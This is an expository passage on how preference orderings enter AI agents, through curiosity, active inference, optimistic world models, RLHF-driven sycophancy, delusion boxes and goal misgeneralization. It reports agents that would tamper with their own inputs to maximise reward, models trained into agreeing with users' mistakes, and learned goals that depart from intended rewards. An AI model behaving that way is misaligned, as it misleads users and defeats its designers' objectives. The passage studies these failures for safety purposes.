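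A simple form of curiosity rewards surprise, measured by the same log loss that a predictor is trained to reduce. The average loss for tiger forecasts is 0.06 at the river and 0.50 in the field. A forager rewarded only for surprise would therefore cross the field, and would prefer the days on which it met a tiger, because they are more surprising. The loss that ranks forecasts during a predictor's training thus ranks outcomes when an agent acts to increase it. Rewarding improvement in the forecasts would reduce the problem, because the field would stop providing reward once the forager had learned the correct chance of meeting a tiger there.

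Byrnes thinks an intelligent machine would need curiosity early in training, when it knows too little to tell how information might be useful. Later it could seek information as a means to other goals. But curiosity alone might lead it to study the shapes of clouds forever. Human newborns seem to have innate mechanisms that direct their attention to faces and speech, and Byrnes expects machines to need something similar.

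*Empowerment* measures how much an agent's actions can influence what happens to it later. It is one bit at a fork where two actions lead reliably to two different places, and zero in a pit where every action has the same result. Hadi notes that describing agents by their empowerment gives them no reason to do one thing rather than another. But if a builder makes empowerment the reward, the agent prefers the fork to the pit.

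*Occupancy maximisation* rewards an agent for keeping its future actions and states as varied as possible. This can create a preference for survival. Suppose the forager's reward each day is the unpredictability of its choice of route, and that a tiger attack is always fatal.

| How often it takes the river | Average unpredictability per day | Expected days of life | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
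| Half the time | 0.69 | 9.5 | 6.6 |
| Nine days in ten | 0.33 | 34.5 | 11.2 |
| Every day | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The forager does best by avoiding the field on most days because death ends all variety, even though nobody has assigned a value to food or tigers. It still crosses the field one day in ten, which a forager that valued safety for its own sake would not do.

Juechems and Summerfield observe that most systems with intrinsic motivation use it to supplement an external reward. That makes sense if the designer wants a particular result. Curiosity can help a forager discover where food is, but the forager needs a separate reward to value food.

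### Written rewards and drives compared

A designer can imitate a drive by giving a robot a set point for its battery charge, but most of what people want from a robot doesn't correspond to anything in its body.

| | Written reward | Biological drive |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what sets it | A designer, sometimes using other people's comparisons | Evolution, through differences in survival and reproduction |
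| What it depends on | Anything the designer can measure, such as a game score or a bank balance | Bodily variables such as energy, water and temperature, with taste and smell as early estimates |
| Whether it changes with the body's state | Only if the designer includes that state, such as a robot's battery charge | Yes; the same meal can be worth 36, 12 or −4 |
| How it fails | The learner raises the number in a way the designer didn't intend, such as by hacking the bank | A cue misleads the animal, as saccharin does, or inherited settings don't suit new surroundings |

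## Writing a goal as a prediction

A hungry animal that eats until it reaches its set point is reducing a drive. We could also say it predicts that its body will be near the set point, then acts to make that prediction true. *Active inference*, a theory from neuroscience, treats all action this way. It is the hardest case for the claim that acting requires an ordering over outcomes and predicting does not, because it seems to make acting a kind of predicting.

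Levine gives the example of a creature that expects a body temperature of 37°C. It finds cold surprising, so it puts on a coat. The creature's expectation is a *goal distribution*, a probability distribution over observations that gives high probability to the ones the agent wants to receive.

### Expected free energy

The agent uses its world model to compare policies by their *expected free energy*, where lower is better. In Levine's version,

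$$G(\pi)=\sum_t \mathbb{E}_{x_t\sim Q_\pi}\big[-\log g(x_t)\big]-\sum_t I_\pi(z_t;x_t).$$

Here $g$ is the goal distribution, $x_t$ is the observation at step $t$, and $z_t$ is the state of the world at that step, which the agent may not see directly. $Q_\pi$ is the world model's forecast if the agent follows policy $\pi$. The formula has two parts:

- *Expected surprise*, $\mathbb{E}[-\log g(x_t)]$. An observation is surprising if the goal distribution gives it a low probability. The agent averages this surprise over the observations it forecasts.
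- *Information*, $I_\pi(z_t;x_t)$. This is how much the agent expects the observation to reduce its uncertainty about the state of the world. The formula subtracts it, so the agent favours policies that teach it something.

Suppose the goal distribution assigns probability 0.9 to being warm and 0.1 to being cold. The surprise is 0.105 for warm and 2.303 for cold. The agent's chance of being warm is 0.8 with a coat and 0.3 without one. The expected surprise is therefore 0.8 × 0.105 + 0.2 × 2.303 = 0.54 with the coat and 0.3 × 0.105 + 0.7 × 2.303 = 1.64 without it, so the agent has a reason to put the coat on.

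This calculation uses two kinds of probability for warmth. The 0.8 and 0.3 are forecasts, which the agent should revise if the coat turns out to have holes. The 0.9 represents the agent's goal, so evidence about coats or weather doesn't bear on it. An agent that mistook the 0.9 for a forecast would expect to be warm even without the coat and would leave it at home.

### The utility function inside the goal distribution

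Levine shows how to translate a goal distribution into a utility function. If the utility of each observation is $\log g(x_t)$, then warm has a utility of −0.105 and cold has a utility of −2.303. The expected utility is −0.54 with the coat and −1.64 without it. These values are the expected surprise with the sign reversed, so an agent that minimises expected surprise also maximises expected utility. Its goal distribution ranks warm above cold because it gives warm a probability of 0.9 and cold a probability of 0.1.

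The translation also works in the other direction. Levine notes that any bounded utility on observations equals the logarithm of some goal distribution plus a constant. The forager's four utilities range from 10 for being fed and safe down to −100 for being hungry and caught. Raising $e$ to the power of each utility and dividing by the sum of the results gives the forager's goal distribution. The expected surprise is then 5 for the river and 21 for the field, so the river is better by 16, the same margin as with utilities.

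The forager's goal distribution would be absurd as a prediction. It gives being hungry and caught a probability of less than one in $10^{47}$, while the world model gives it a probability of 0.02 in the field. The goal distribution's probabilities make sense only as a measure of how much the forager wants to avoid the tiger.

The notation limits which orderings a designer can write. The utility adds up over time and depends only on observations, so an agent that senses warmth through a thermometer could get the same utility by warming only the thermometer. Also, if the designer gives tigers a probability of 0, every route with any chance of a tiger has infinite expected surprise, so the river and the field tie.

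*The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* (Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues, 2022) points out that rewards in reinforcement learning are part of the environment, whereas preferences in active inference belong to the agent, which pursues them in any environment. This difference in design moves the ordering over outcomes from the environment to the agent but does not remove it.

### What the information term adds

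An ordinary utility maximiser values information only for the later choices it might improve, as with the forager's trial day in the field. An active inference agent values information directly, one step ahead, which Levine describes as a substitute for full planning that takes less computation.

Suppose there is a 0.2 chance that a tiger is in the field, and a forager could find out for certain by climbing a nearby hill. The climb would provide 0.50 nats of information. A forager heading home with no more routes to choose would still count that information as a gain, but a utility maximiser in the same position would not. Mazzaglia and colleagues also count information about the world model, such as how often tigers visit the field.

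The information term also changes the agent's attitude to warmth. Suppose the agent can feel exactly whether it is warm, and a heated suit would guarantee warmth. The agent learns nothing from feeling warm in the suit, because it already knew it would be warm.

| Option | Chance of warmth | Expected surprise | Information | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No coat | 0.3 | 1.64 | 0.61 | 1.03 |
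| Coat | 0.8 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.04 |
| Heated suit | 1 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |

The coat scores better than the suit, even though the suit is certain to keep the agent warm. An option with a 0.9 chance of warmth would be best, with an expected free energy of 0, because its forecast would match the goal distribution exactly. *Active inference* (Sajid, Ball and colleagues, 2019) describes the difference in general terms. A reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an active inference agent aims to experience outcomes in proportion to their probabilities in the goal distribution.

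No utility function over warm and cold could produce this preference. If warm is better than cold, the independence axiom implies that guaranteed warmth is better than any gamble between the two. Expected free energy still ranks all policies, because it gives each one a number. Like the preference relations that Colaço Carr and colleagues studied, it ranks whole forecasts rather than single outcomes.

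A designer who wants the agent to be as warm as possible can give warm a probability of 0.9999 instead of 0.9. The suit then scores 0.0001 and the coat 1.34. Both goal distributions rank warm above cold, but the more concentrated one makes the agent give up less warmth for information. The designer therefore has to choose the probabilities as carefully as the magnitudes of a written reward.

### The dark-room problem

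Suppose an agent had no goal distribution and only tried to avoid surprise relative to its own forecasts. Its expected surprise would be 0.50 with the coat and 0.61 without it. The heated suit would reduce this to 0, but so would lying in a snowdrift, where the agent would be certain to be cold. Such an agent should find the most predictable place it can and stay there.

This is the *dark-room problem*. In a version quoted in a review of *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith writes that to reduce surprise "you would stay in a dark room and never come out". He concludes that perception and action must have some purpose beyond reducing surprise.

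The usual reply is that surprise depends on the agent's model. According to *Exploration, novelty, surprise, and free energy minimization* (2013), agents have prior beliefs that define what surprises them. Some of these are innate, such as an aversion to dehydration or low blood sugar, so most agents would find a long stay in a dark room very surprising. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) adds that a bat might not find it surprising.

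The reply explains why people leave dark rooms by giving them an ordering. An aversion to dehydration ranks being dehydrated below having enough water. The aversion can't be an ordinary forecast. Someone who had spent a year in a dark room would predict darkness tomorrow with near certainty, so their forecast would no longer make darkness surprising. If they still tried to get out, the "belief" that made darkness surprising would be a preference. The 2018 paper makes a similar distinction: without preferences, minimising free energy only fits the agent's model to its surroundings, while preferences make the agent seek particular experiences.

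The 2013 paper also distinguishes avoiding dark rooms from exploring. A goal distribution concentrated on one well-lit room would get an agent out of the dark, but it would then stay in that room. The information term gives the agent a reason to look elsewhere.

Another reply is that agents leave dark rooms because they are optimistic about finding information and useful things outside. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* (2024) objects that an agent that seeks out dark rooms is equally "optimistic" about finding the darkness it expects. Optimism therefore can't explain why one agent leaves and another stays. The agents differ in which outcomes are normal for them under their models, which is again a difference in goal distribution.

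### Agents on a frozen lake

Sajid and colleagues compared active inference with reinforcement learning in *FrozenLake*, a simple computer game. Their version was a three-by-three grid with a Frisbee on one square and a hole on another. The agent knew where the two squares were but not which one held the Frisbee. Each episode ended when the agent reached either square or had taken 15 steps. The agent scored 100 for reaching the Frisbee.

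The active inference agent had log-preferences of 4 for the Frisbee and −4 for the hole, which made the Frisbee about 3,000 times as probable as the hole in its goal distribution. A second version had no preferences. Two other agents used *Q-learning*, which learns a value for each action in each place. A Bayesian agent learned probabilities for the effects of its moves and the location of the reward, then used them to plan. Each agent played 200 trials of 500 episodes. In half of the comparison the Frisbee and the hole stayed in place, and in the other half they swapped places five times.

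| Agent | Average score, fixed | Average score, swapping |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, 10 per cent random moves | 97.8 | 66.1 |
| Q-learning, random moves phased out | 80.4 | 65.1 |
| Bayesian reinforcement learning | 99.8 | 64.4 |
| Active inference | 99.9 | 98.9 |
| Active inference without preferences | 50.0 | 50.2 |

The active inference agent's large lead after the swaps is weak evidence about how to write a goal, because its world model included both possible layouts. After one failed episode, it could infer that the Frisbee and the hole had swapped. The Bayesian agent had no such model and had to unlearn its earlier counts. Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a richer model might do as well.

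A further experiment tests the goal more directly. Sajid and colleagues kept the layout fixed, varied the rewards and gave the active inference agent matching preferences. With a reward for the Frisbee alone, the Bayesian agent scored 99.7 and the active inference agent 99.5. With a penalty for the hole and no rewards, every agent went in circles until time ran out. The two agents with explicit beliefs avoided both squares because either might be the hole. Sajid and colleagues conclude that treating preferences as a reward function can produce identical behaviour in the two frameworks, although they warn that one small game doesn't represent all environments.

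They also argue that an agent does not always need a reward function, because even without preferences every policy has some value as a source of information. Their agent without preferences kept moving, but it reached the Frisbee and the hole about half the time each, because finding either one reveals where the other is. Once it had learned the layout, its behaviour no longer had a purpose. An agent that values only information still ranks informative outcomes above uninformative ones, which is enough to make it explore but not to make it prefer the Frisbee to the hole.

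### Learning to want what usually happens

Sajid and colleagues then let agents learn their goal distributions from experience. Each agent began with no preferences and counted the outcomes it encountered. Frequent outcomes became more probable in its goal distribution, so it came to prefer them.

Suppose an agent starts with a count of 1 for each of three outcomes: finding the Frisbee, falling in the hole and neither. If it falls in the hole four times, the counts become 1, 5 and 1. Its goal distribution now gives the hole a probability of 5/7 and the Frisbee 1/7, so falling in the hole is 1.61 nats less surprising than finding the Frisbee, which gives the agent a reason to fall in again.

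In the simulations, some agents became Frisbee-seekers and others hole-seekers, depending on what they had encountered first. When agents could learn about both the lake and their own preferences, they explored at first, but after five trials they went straight to the hole. Sajid and colleagues count this as success within active inference because the agent behaves consistently, even though it is a failure by the game's score.

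The dark-room problem returns if the goal distribution follows experience, because the agent can then learn to prefer the dark room. The usual reply to the problem depends on preferences that persist despite contrary experience, such as an aversion to dehydration that survives a drought. If a designer lets the agent learn the whole goal distribution, the agent will still have an ordering over outcomes, but that ordering will depend on chance events early in its experience.

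### Soft, hard and shaped goals

A designer who sets the goal distribution still has to decide how concentrated it should be and whether it should change from step to step. Torresan, Kanai and Baltieri (2025) tested both choices in *Prior preferences in active inference agents*. Their agents started in one corner of a three-by-three grid and had four moves to reach the opposite corner. Six of the 256 possible plans succeeded. The agents did not know at first what their moves would do.

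A *hard* goal put nearly all the probability on one square, while a *soft* goal spread it across squares according to their distance from the target. With *goal shaping*, each step had its own target, so the goal distributions marked out a path. Torresan and colleagues trained ten agents of each of the four kinds for 200 episodes.

| | With shaping | Without shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Hard goal | All agents succeeded from the eighth episode on | At least 60 per cent succeeded in most later episodes, after a sharp drop around episode 50 |
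| Soft goal | Slower to learn, with occasional failures later | Similar, with marginally more success overall |

Shaping improved performance, but the shaped agents learned less about how the grid worked. Agents trained without shaping found all six successful routes, so they might cope better if one route became blocked.

Without shaping, the agents sometimes rated failing plans above successful ones. Suppose, to simplify the numbers, that a hard goal assigns a probability of 0.92 to the far corner and 0.01 to each of the other eight squares. An agent familiar with a successful plan knows it will be on a wrong square after each of the first three moves, so the plan scores 3 × 4.61 + 0.08 = 13.90. For a plan it has hardly tried, the agent might consider all nine squares equally likely after every move. Its expected surprise is then 4.10 per move, but subtracting 2.20 for its uncertainty leaves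 1.91, or 7.62 for the whole plan. The unfamiliar plan gets the better (lower) score because the agent is uncertain where it leads.

On expected surprise alone, where lower is better, the successful plan would have scored 13.90 against 16.41. With shaping, each square on the path is the target for its step, so the successful plan scores only 0.33. Softer goals also reduce the problem. In the experiment, agents often reached the corner despite these ratings, because they chose each move by adding up the probabilities of all the plans in which it came next. Trying unfamiliar plans also taught them where those plans led.

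Torresan and colleagues conclude that specifying a goal distribution amounts to designing a reward function. Soft goals correspond to frequent rewards, hard goals to rare ones, and goal shaping to rewarding intermediate steps. A designer who adopts active inference to avoid writing a reward function will have to make the same decisions in different notation.

### Whether the goal shapes the description

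In Levine's account of active inference, a designer can replace the goal distribution without changing the world model. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* challenges this separation, arguing that what an agent treats as a state of the world depends on its goal, so description and evaluation arise together.

Its example is a walk to a park by any of six routes. For someone who only wants to reach the park, all six are equivalent and form a single state. If the walker also wants coffee, the routes divide into those that pass the café and those that don't. The paper calls such groups *telic states*, from the Greek for an end or purpose. It takes the idea from Dharmakīrti, a Buddhist philosopher from around the seventh century, who argued that people group different objects as "cups" because they serve the same purpose.

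Formally, a goal is a ranking of probability distributions over histories, which the paper calls experiences. Distributions ranked equally belong to the same telic state. The agent learns by changing its policy so that its experiences come closer to those in a preferred state.

In one worked example, an agent takes 30 random steps along a line, starting at 0. Its goal is to finish near 2 and avoid finishing near −2, and it ignores differences of less than 0.1 between the probabilities of these outcomes. Its policies therefore fall into three states: those that make finishing near 2 more likely, those that make finishing near −2 more likely, and those for which the difference is too small to count. The agent can change its policy only by a limited amount at a time. When the desired region moves to 2.5, the agent cannot reach the target state in one change, so the algorithm adds detail to the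 goal by inserting an intermediate state, ranked between the starting state and the target.

The paper's model shows how a goal determines which differences an agent can ignore, but not that a description of the world can arise from a goal. To know which experiences a policy will produce, the agent needs the probability of each observation after each history. The paper assumes that the agent already has a fixed model that supplies these probabilities, and does not address how the agent learned them. In the walking example, the streets and the café are already on the map when the agent uses the goal to sort the routes. The paper's model also starts from a ranking, so it offers no example of purposeful action without one.

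The challenge still holds in a weaker form, because an agent with little memory might keep only its telic states. A walker who had stored only "reaches the park" would have no record of which routes pass a café, much as the gatherer with no reason to care about tigers never learned to tell them from deer.

Brains may work partly this way. The paper cites findings that maps in the hippocampus change with an animal's goal, and that prefrontal regions carry both value and map-like information. But a brain that kept a general map and emphasised whichever parts it currently needed could show the same patterns. The paper calls its own predictions about the brain speculative.

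A world model that has learned only what one goal requires may be useless for the next, so a builder who expects to change the goal should also train the model on distinctions that the current goal doesn't need.

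## Choosing the component that holds the ordering

A goal can distort the probabilities in a world model as well as determine how much detail it contains. Suppose the forager's world model multiplies the odds of meeting a tiger by 0.05 only because a tiger would be so bad. In the field, the true probability of meeting a tiger is 0.2, which is odds of 0.25. The model reduces those odds to 0.0125, a probability of about 0.012.

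| Route | True chance of a tiger | Wishful chance | True score | Wishful score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| River | 0.01 | 0.0005 | 5 | 5.95 |
| Field | 0.2 | 0.012 | −11 | 7.77 |

The forager crosses the field expecting 7.77 and averages −11 because its probabilities are wrong. Its ordering is sound and still puts a tiger at −100. A designer who mistook the problem for a lack of caution would have to raise the penalty above about 253 to send the forager back to the river, whereas 15.8 is enough with correct probabilities. If somebody later corrected the probabilities, the forager would be far too cautious.

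A designer's idea of what is desirable can end up in the world model, a language model's answers, the agent's input, the agent's learned values or a separate evaluator. Each of these goes wrong differently, so an assessor has to look for different evidence for each.

### World models that expect success

Missing data has the same effect as writing the 0.05 into the model. A complete record of 1,000 crossings would have 200 with a tiger and 800 without. If the record leaves out 19 of every 20 crossings with a tiger, perhaps because few of those foragers came home to report, it has 10 with a tiger and 800 without. A predictor that fits this record perfectly gives a tiger a probability of 0.012. The training loss can't reveal the mistake, because the forecast is right for the record.

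Robot builders often create records like this because they mostly keep successful demonstrations. In *MiraBench*, Yang, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested twelve configurations of video models that predict what a robot's action will do. They altered successful actions so that they should fail, for example by loosening the grip or releasing the object early, and measured how often the predicted video showed the failure. The best configuration scored 87.2 per cent and the worst 12.8.

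More training on successes made this worse for the 2-billion-parameter version of DreamDojo. The share of ordinary tasks completed in its videos rose from 14 to 92 per cent, while the share of failures it preserved fell from 48.7 to 23.1 per cent. A 14-billion-parameter version preserved only 12.8 per cent of failures even without that training, so a larger model doesn't seem to solve the problem. The scores came from automated judges that agreed with people a little over 85 per cent of the time, so small differences are unreliable, but these are large.

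Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, studied a released robot model that also assigns a value to each sequence of actions. They collected 484 sequences that failed when run, and the model gave 79 per cent of these a value above 0.5. A randomly chosen success received a higher value than a randomly chosen failure 49.7 per cent of the time, about what chance would give. The values were therefore too optimistic and also hardly depended on whether the actions worked.

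To repair it, Xu and colleagues deliberately created failures by altering successful demonstrations, then ran each altered version, recorded the outcome, and trained the model on the results. The share of failures with a value above 0.5 fell to 30 per cent, and the model ranked a success above a failure 74 per cent of the time. The results varied between training runs, and in the worst of four the share was 43 per cent. They also depended on the kind of failure. In a matched comparison, the gap between the average values of successes and failures was 0.124 after training on altered demonstrations, but 0.014 after training on the same number of failures from the robot's own fresh attempts. An altered demonstration has the same starting point as a success, so the model has to use the action to tell them apart.

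A low rate of optimism can be misleading by itself. On another set of tasks, the original model gave only 2.5 per cent of failures a value above 0.5, but it gave nearly every outcome a low value, including 99.7 per cent of successes at 0.5 or less. An assessor therefore needs to count both kinds of mistake.

### How planning for success changes the forecast

Optimism can also enter through the planning method, even when the world model starts out correct. One way to plan is to assume that the task will succeed and ask which actions would then be likely. Sergey Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (he is not the Lionel Levine of *Math for AI Safety*), shows what this assumption does. Write $p(\tau)$ for the true probability of a history $\tau$ and $R(\tau)$ for its total reward. Assuming success gives

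$$p(\tau \mid \text{success}) \ \propto\ p(\tau)\,e^{R(\tau)}.$$

When each action has exactly one possible result, this only makes good actions more likely, but when chance plays a part, it also makes good luck more likely. If a day with a tiger earns 3 less than a day without one, the odds of a tiger fall by a factor of $e^{3}$, or about 20, which gives the forager's wishful probability of 0.05. With the forager's actual penalty of 100, the forecast probability of a tiger is practically zero.

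The planner then scores each route by $\log \mathbb{E}[e^{R}]$ instead of the ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[R]$. The field scores 9.67 and the river 9.48, so the forager crosses the field. A single very good outcome dominates the score, however bad the others are. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls this optimism "an artifact of exact inference in the model, not a feature". Sergey Levine's remedy is to keep the world model's probabilities fixed and let the assumption of success change only the policy. The planner then uses the ordinary average again, which is 5 for the river and −11 for the field, so the forager chooses the river.

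The Decision Transformer has a similar problem because it predicts actions and results as a single sequence and then conditions on a good result. Villaflor, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such methods struggle to tell whether a good result came from the driver's actions or from chance, which leads to dangerously optimistic behaviour in simulated driving. They trained a policy and a world model separately and searched for plans that worked well across several possible futures. This approach performed better on their driving tasks.

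Some designers want the world model to be optimistic because this encourages exploration. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) adds a term to the world model's loss that makes imagined steps more probable when they lead to better results than expected. The term has the same form as the loss that trains the policy, so the world model and the policy both learn to favour good outcomes. A forager that wrongly believed the field was full of tigers would never go there to find out, while an optimistic one would go and correct its forecast. This works if the model keeps learning and a wrong forecast does little harm. If the field does have tigers, an optimistic forager may be killed before it can learn from its mistake.

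A builder can check for wishful forecasts by plotting predicted success rates against actual ones. *DreamTrue* (2026) did this for robot policies under 24 combinations of task, policy and difficulty. For the baseline world models, the best-fitting line was $y = 0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the true success rate and $y$ the predicted one. The bias would barely show if the builder tested only good policies, because a policy that succeeds 90 per cent of the time would get a prediction of 91 per cent, while one that succeeds 10 per cent of the time would get 18 per cent.

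### Language models that give people the answers they like

People increasingly use a language model as a source of facts, which makes it a kind of predictor. Its developers usually also train it on people's preferences between answers, by fitting a reward to comparisons. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, the ideal result of that training is

$$\pi(y \mid x)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)},$$

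where $\pi_{\text{base}}$ gives the original model's probability of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r$ is the fitted reward, and $\beta$ sets how hard the training pushes. This is the formula for assuming success, with answers in place of histories.

*Sycophancy* is agreement with a user's mistaken belief. Suppose a villager says the field is surely safe and asks whether to cross, and the original model would agree 20 per cent of the time. If agreeing answers earn 1 more in reward and $\beta$ is 3, the odds of agreement rise by a factor of 20, and the trained model agrees 83 per cent of the time. If the original model agreed only once in 1,000 times, the trained model would agree 2 per cent of the time. Preference training therefore does most harm when the original model was unsure, which is also when the user most needs an honest answer.

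Whether training raises or lowers sycophancy depends on which answers the reward favours. With gentle training, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers have a higher average reward than correcting ones. With stronger training, the few highest-scoring answers matter more than the average, so the effect can reverse. Choosing the best-scoring of several drafts has a similar effect without further training. In the paper's experiments, higher rewards for agreement were common, and behaviour drifted in every configuration. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to keep sycophancy from rising above the original model's level.

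Preference training also seems to damage *calibration*, the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report documented this. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of six newer models on multiple-choice questions. It grouped the answer options by the model's confidence and measured the gap in each group between that confidence and the share of options that were correct. On average, instruction tuning and the chat format raised accuracy from 68 to 73 per cent, but also widened the calibration gap from 6 to 22 percentage points. The gap grew least for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, from 6 to 11, and most for the smallest Gemma 3, from 6 to 42.

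The same models were also more confident in an answer when the conversation presented it as theirs rather than the user's. The difference averaged 16 to 27 points, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. So a user can get a less inflated confidence estimate by pasting the model's answer back as if the user had written it.

Instruction tuning combines several kinds of training, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of preferences. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) comes closer by training one model, Qwen3-4B, on identical data with different methods. Supervised training, which imitates the correct answers, left the model well calibrated, while reinforcement learning and training on preference pairs made its calibration worse. In the classification tasks, each pair consisted of the correct label and a random wrong one. No judges chose between them, so judges' tastes can't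 explain the worse calibration on those tasks.

A better explanation is that rewards and log losses have different best answers. Suppose a tiger is in the field on 20 per cent of days. Under log loss, a predictor does best to give the tiger a probability of 0.2. If it earns a point for naming the right outcome, it does best to say "no tiger" every day, with complete confidence, and is right 80 per cent of the time. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) gives a similar theory, which predicts that models trained on log loss will give calibrated answers. The theory gives no reason to expect calibrated answers from models trained on rewards, even rewards for verified correctness, though it doesn't rule them out. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same as a wrong answer, so developers who train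 a model for a high score also train it to guess.

A designer who needs probabilities therefore has a good reason to take them from a version of the model without preference training and use the preference-trained version for conversation. An assessor can test for sycophancy by asking the same factual question twice, stating opposite opinions as the user, and checking that the answer stays the same.

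### Agents that value their own input

In 2011, Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau described another way for an ordering to fail, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. They asked what agents with different goals would do with a *delusion box*, a programmable device that sits between the world and an agent's senses and lets the agent change what it observes.

An agent that maximises a reward signal would program the box to show the highest reward. An agent that seeks a particular observation would make the box display it. An agent that wants to predict its input would choose something monotonous, much like an agent that settles in a dark room. Only an agent that seeks knowledge of the world would leave the box alone, because it would learn nothing from a picture it chose itself.

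For the forager, the box could be a pair of goggles. Suppose its utility is 10 for seeing food and −100 for seeing a tiger. Walking to the river has an expected utility of 5. Staying at home in goggles that show a plate of fish has a utility of 10, so the forager stays at home and starves. A better world model wouldn't help, because the forager already correctly predicts that the goggles will show fish. Its mistake is ranking outcomes by what it sees. An active inference agent that warms only its thermometer makes the same mistake.

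The usual reply is to define utility over the world as the agent models it. Daniel Dewey took a step in this direction in *Learning What to Value* (2011), where the agent no longer maximises a reward that arrives from outside. It applies a utility function itself, or weighs several candidate functions by how probable each is given what it has seen. Bill Hibbard's *Model-Based Utility Functions* (2012) splits the calculation in two. The agent first infers a model of the world from its whole history, and then computes utility from the state of that model. If $h$ is the history and $z$ a possible state of the world, we can write this as

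$$U(h)=\sum_z P(z\mid h)\,u(z).$$

The forager remembers putting on the goggles, so its model represents it as seeing fish but having none. That state is worth 0, so the river is again the better option.

The designer has to make the agent plan by using today's model to score what it expects to be true tomorrow, regardless of what it will believe by then. If it instead scored what it expects to believe, a drug that made it forget the goggles would restore the 10.

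It is harder to tell the agent which part of its model represents food, because the designer can't know in advance which learned pattern that will be. The steering subsystem in Byrnes's theory of the brain has the same problem with the concept of debt. Hibbard's approach requires a description that the agent can match to structures in its learned model, so it depends on assumptions about the world and won't work in every environment.

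The designer could instead label examples. Suppose someone watches the forager's camera and marks 1,000 scenes that contain food, and a classifier learns which states of the world model go with the marks. "There is food" fits all 1,000 marks, but so does "the camera shows food". If the classifier learned the second concept, the forager would go back to the goggles. Separating the two concepts would require examples where the camera is wrong, labelled by someone who knows what was really there. Also, if the world model keeps learning, the pattern that once stood for food may come to stand for something else.

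A learned model may not have a concept that matches the designer's. Lionel Levine asks whether two models that make identical predictions must have internal variables that translate into each other, or whether an alien mind could divide the world in ways people couldn't express. He cites Wentworth and Lorell's work on *natural latents* as a first answer, which gives conditions under which a translation must exist. Until someone shows that large networks meet conditions like these, a designer who points at a learned concept should test whether the pointer picks out what they intended, especially in cases where appearance and reality differ.

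### Learned values that depart from the reward

An agent trained with a correct reward function can still pursue something else. Lauro Langosco and colleagues showed this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In one experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a game in which it runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. The coin was always at the far right during training. When the researchers moved it, the agent often ran past it to the end of the level. The agent still jumped over obstacles and avoided enemies, so the failure was in its goal rather than its skills.

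Another agent learned to find cheese in a maze where the cheese was always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still tended to go to that corner. A third agent earned rewards for opening chests, and each chest required a key. During training there were more chests than keys, so every key was useful. When there were more keys than chests, the agent kept collecting keys it could not use, much as the forager who has learned to value sticks might keep cutting them after the fish have gone.

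Reading the reward function would not have revealed any of these faults, because it rewarded coins, cheese and chests, as the designers intended. In the training levels the coin was always at the right-hand end, so going right earned as much reward as going to the coin. Putting the coin somewhere else in even a few per cent of training levels made the agents much better at reaching it. That is encouraging for a designer who can guess which two things an agent might confuse, but nobody can list every such pair.

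Alex Turner draws a more general conclusion in his essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). In most reinforcement learning, the policy doesn't receive the reward. The training program uses the reward to adjust the policy, strengthening the computations that preceded the reward. A policy can therefore end up pursuing coins, corners or nothing in particular, without representing reward. On this view, Ring and Orseau's agent uses the delusion box because they defined it to maximise future reward, which a policy trained on rewards need not do. If the policy has never programmed the box, training has never strengthened the habit of programming it.

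One reply is that some systems do use predicted reward directly. If a program searches through plans and picks the one that a learned reward model scores highest, that score is its target while it runs. Turner's argument is about what training instils in a policy, so it gives little reassurance about such a planner.

Another reply is that training a very capable system on many tasks might favour a policy that aims at the reward itself, if the system understands how its training works. Going right and collecting keys each fail on some tasks, while pursuing whatever earns reward succeeds on all of them. Turner's defender can answer that training only strengthens computations that occur, and that a policy already earning high rewards for another reason leaves little to strengthen.

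The definition of reinforcement learning doesn't settle this, and the CoinRun agents were far too simple to do so. Lionel Levine thinks that a theory that could predict a system's effective goal from its training would be an important advance, and that nobody has one yet. For now, an assessor has to test the system in situations where the likely goals lead to different actions.

### The case for a separate evaluator

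A designer can avoid some of these failures by keeping the ordering in an evaluator, separate from the world model. Sergey Levine recommends the same idea in mathematical form, holding the forecast fixed while the policy changes. Bengio and colleagues want to put any goals their system needs outside the predictor, in explicit code that people can audit.

Faults are easier to find when the world model and the evaluator are separate. The robot model that Xu and colleagues tested predicts actions, images and values with one network. When it gives a failing action a high value, a builder can't tell from the number alone whether the network predicts that the action will succeed or rates failure too highly. With separate components, the builder can compare the forecasts with what happened and the ratings with people's judgements, then replace a faulty evaluator and keep the world model.

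But evaluators make mistakes too. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a vision-language model to score predicted videos of robots from 0 to 5. In some videos the scene hardly changed, yet the evaluator gave scores of 5, 5 and 4, as if the robot had finished or nearly finished its task. Over about 100 videos, its scores averaged about one point higher than people's. Such inflated scores can lead an agent with an accurate world model to choose the same bad plans it would choose if its evaluator were accurate and its world model too optimistic.

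### Planning finds the model's mistakes

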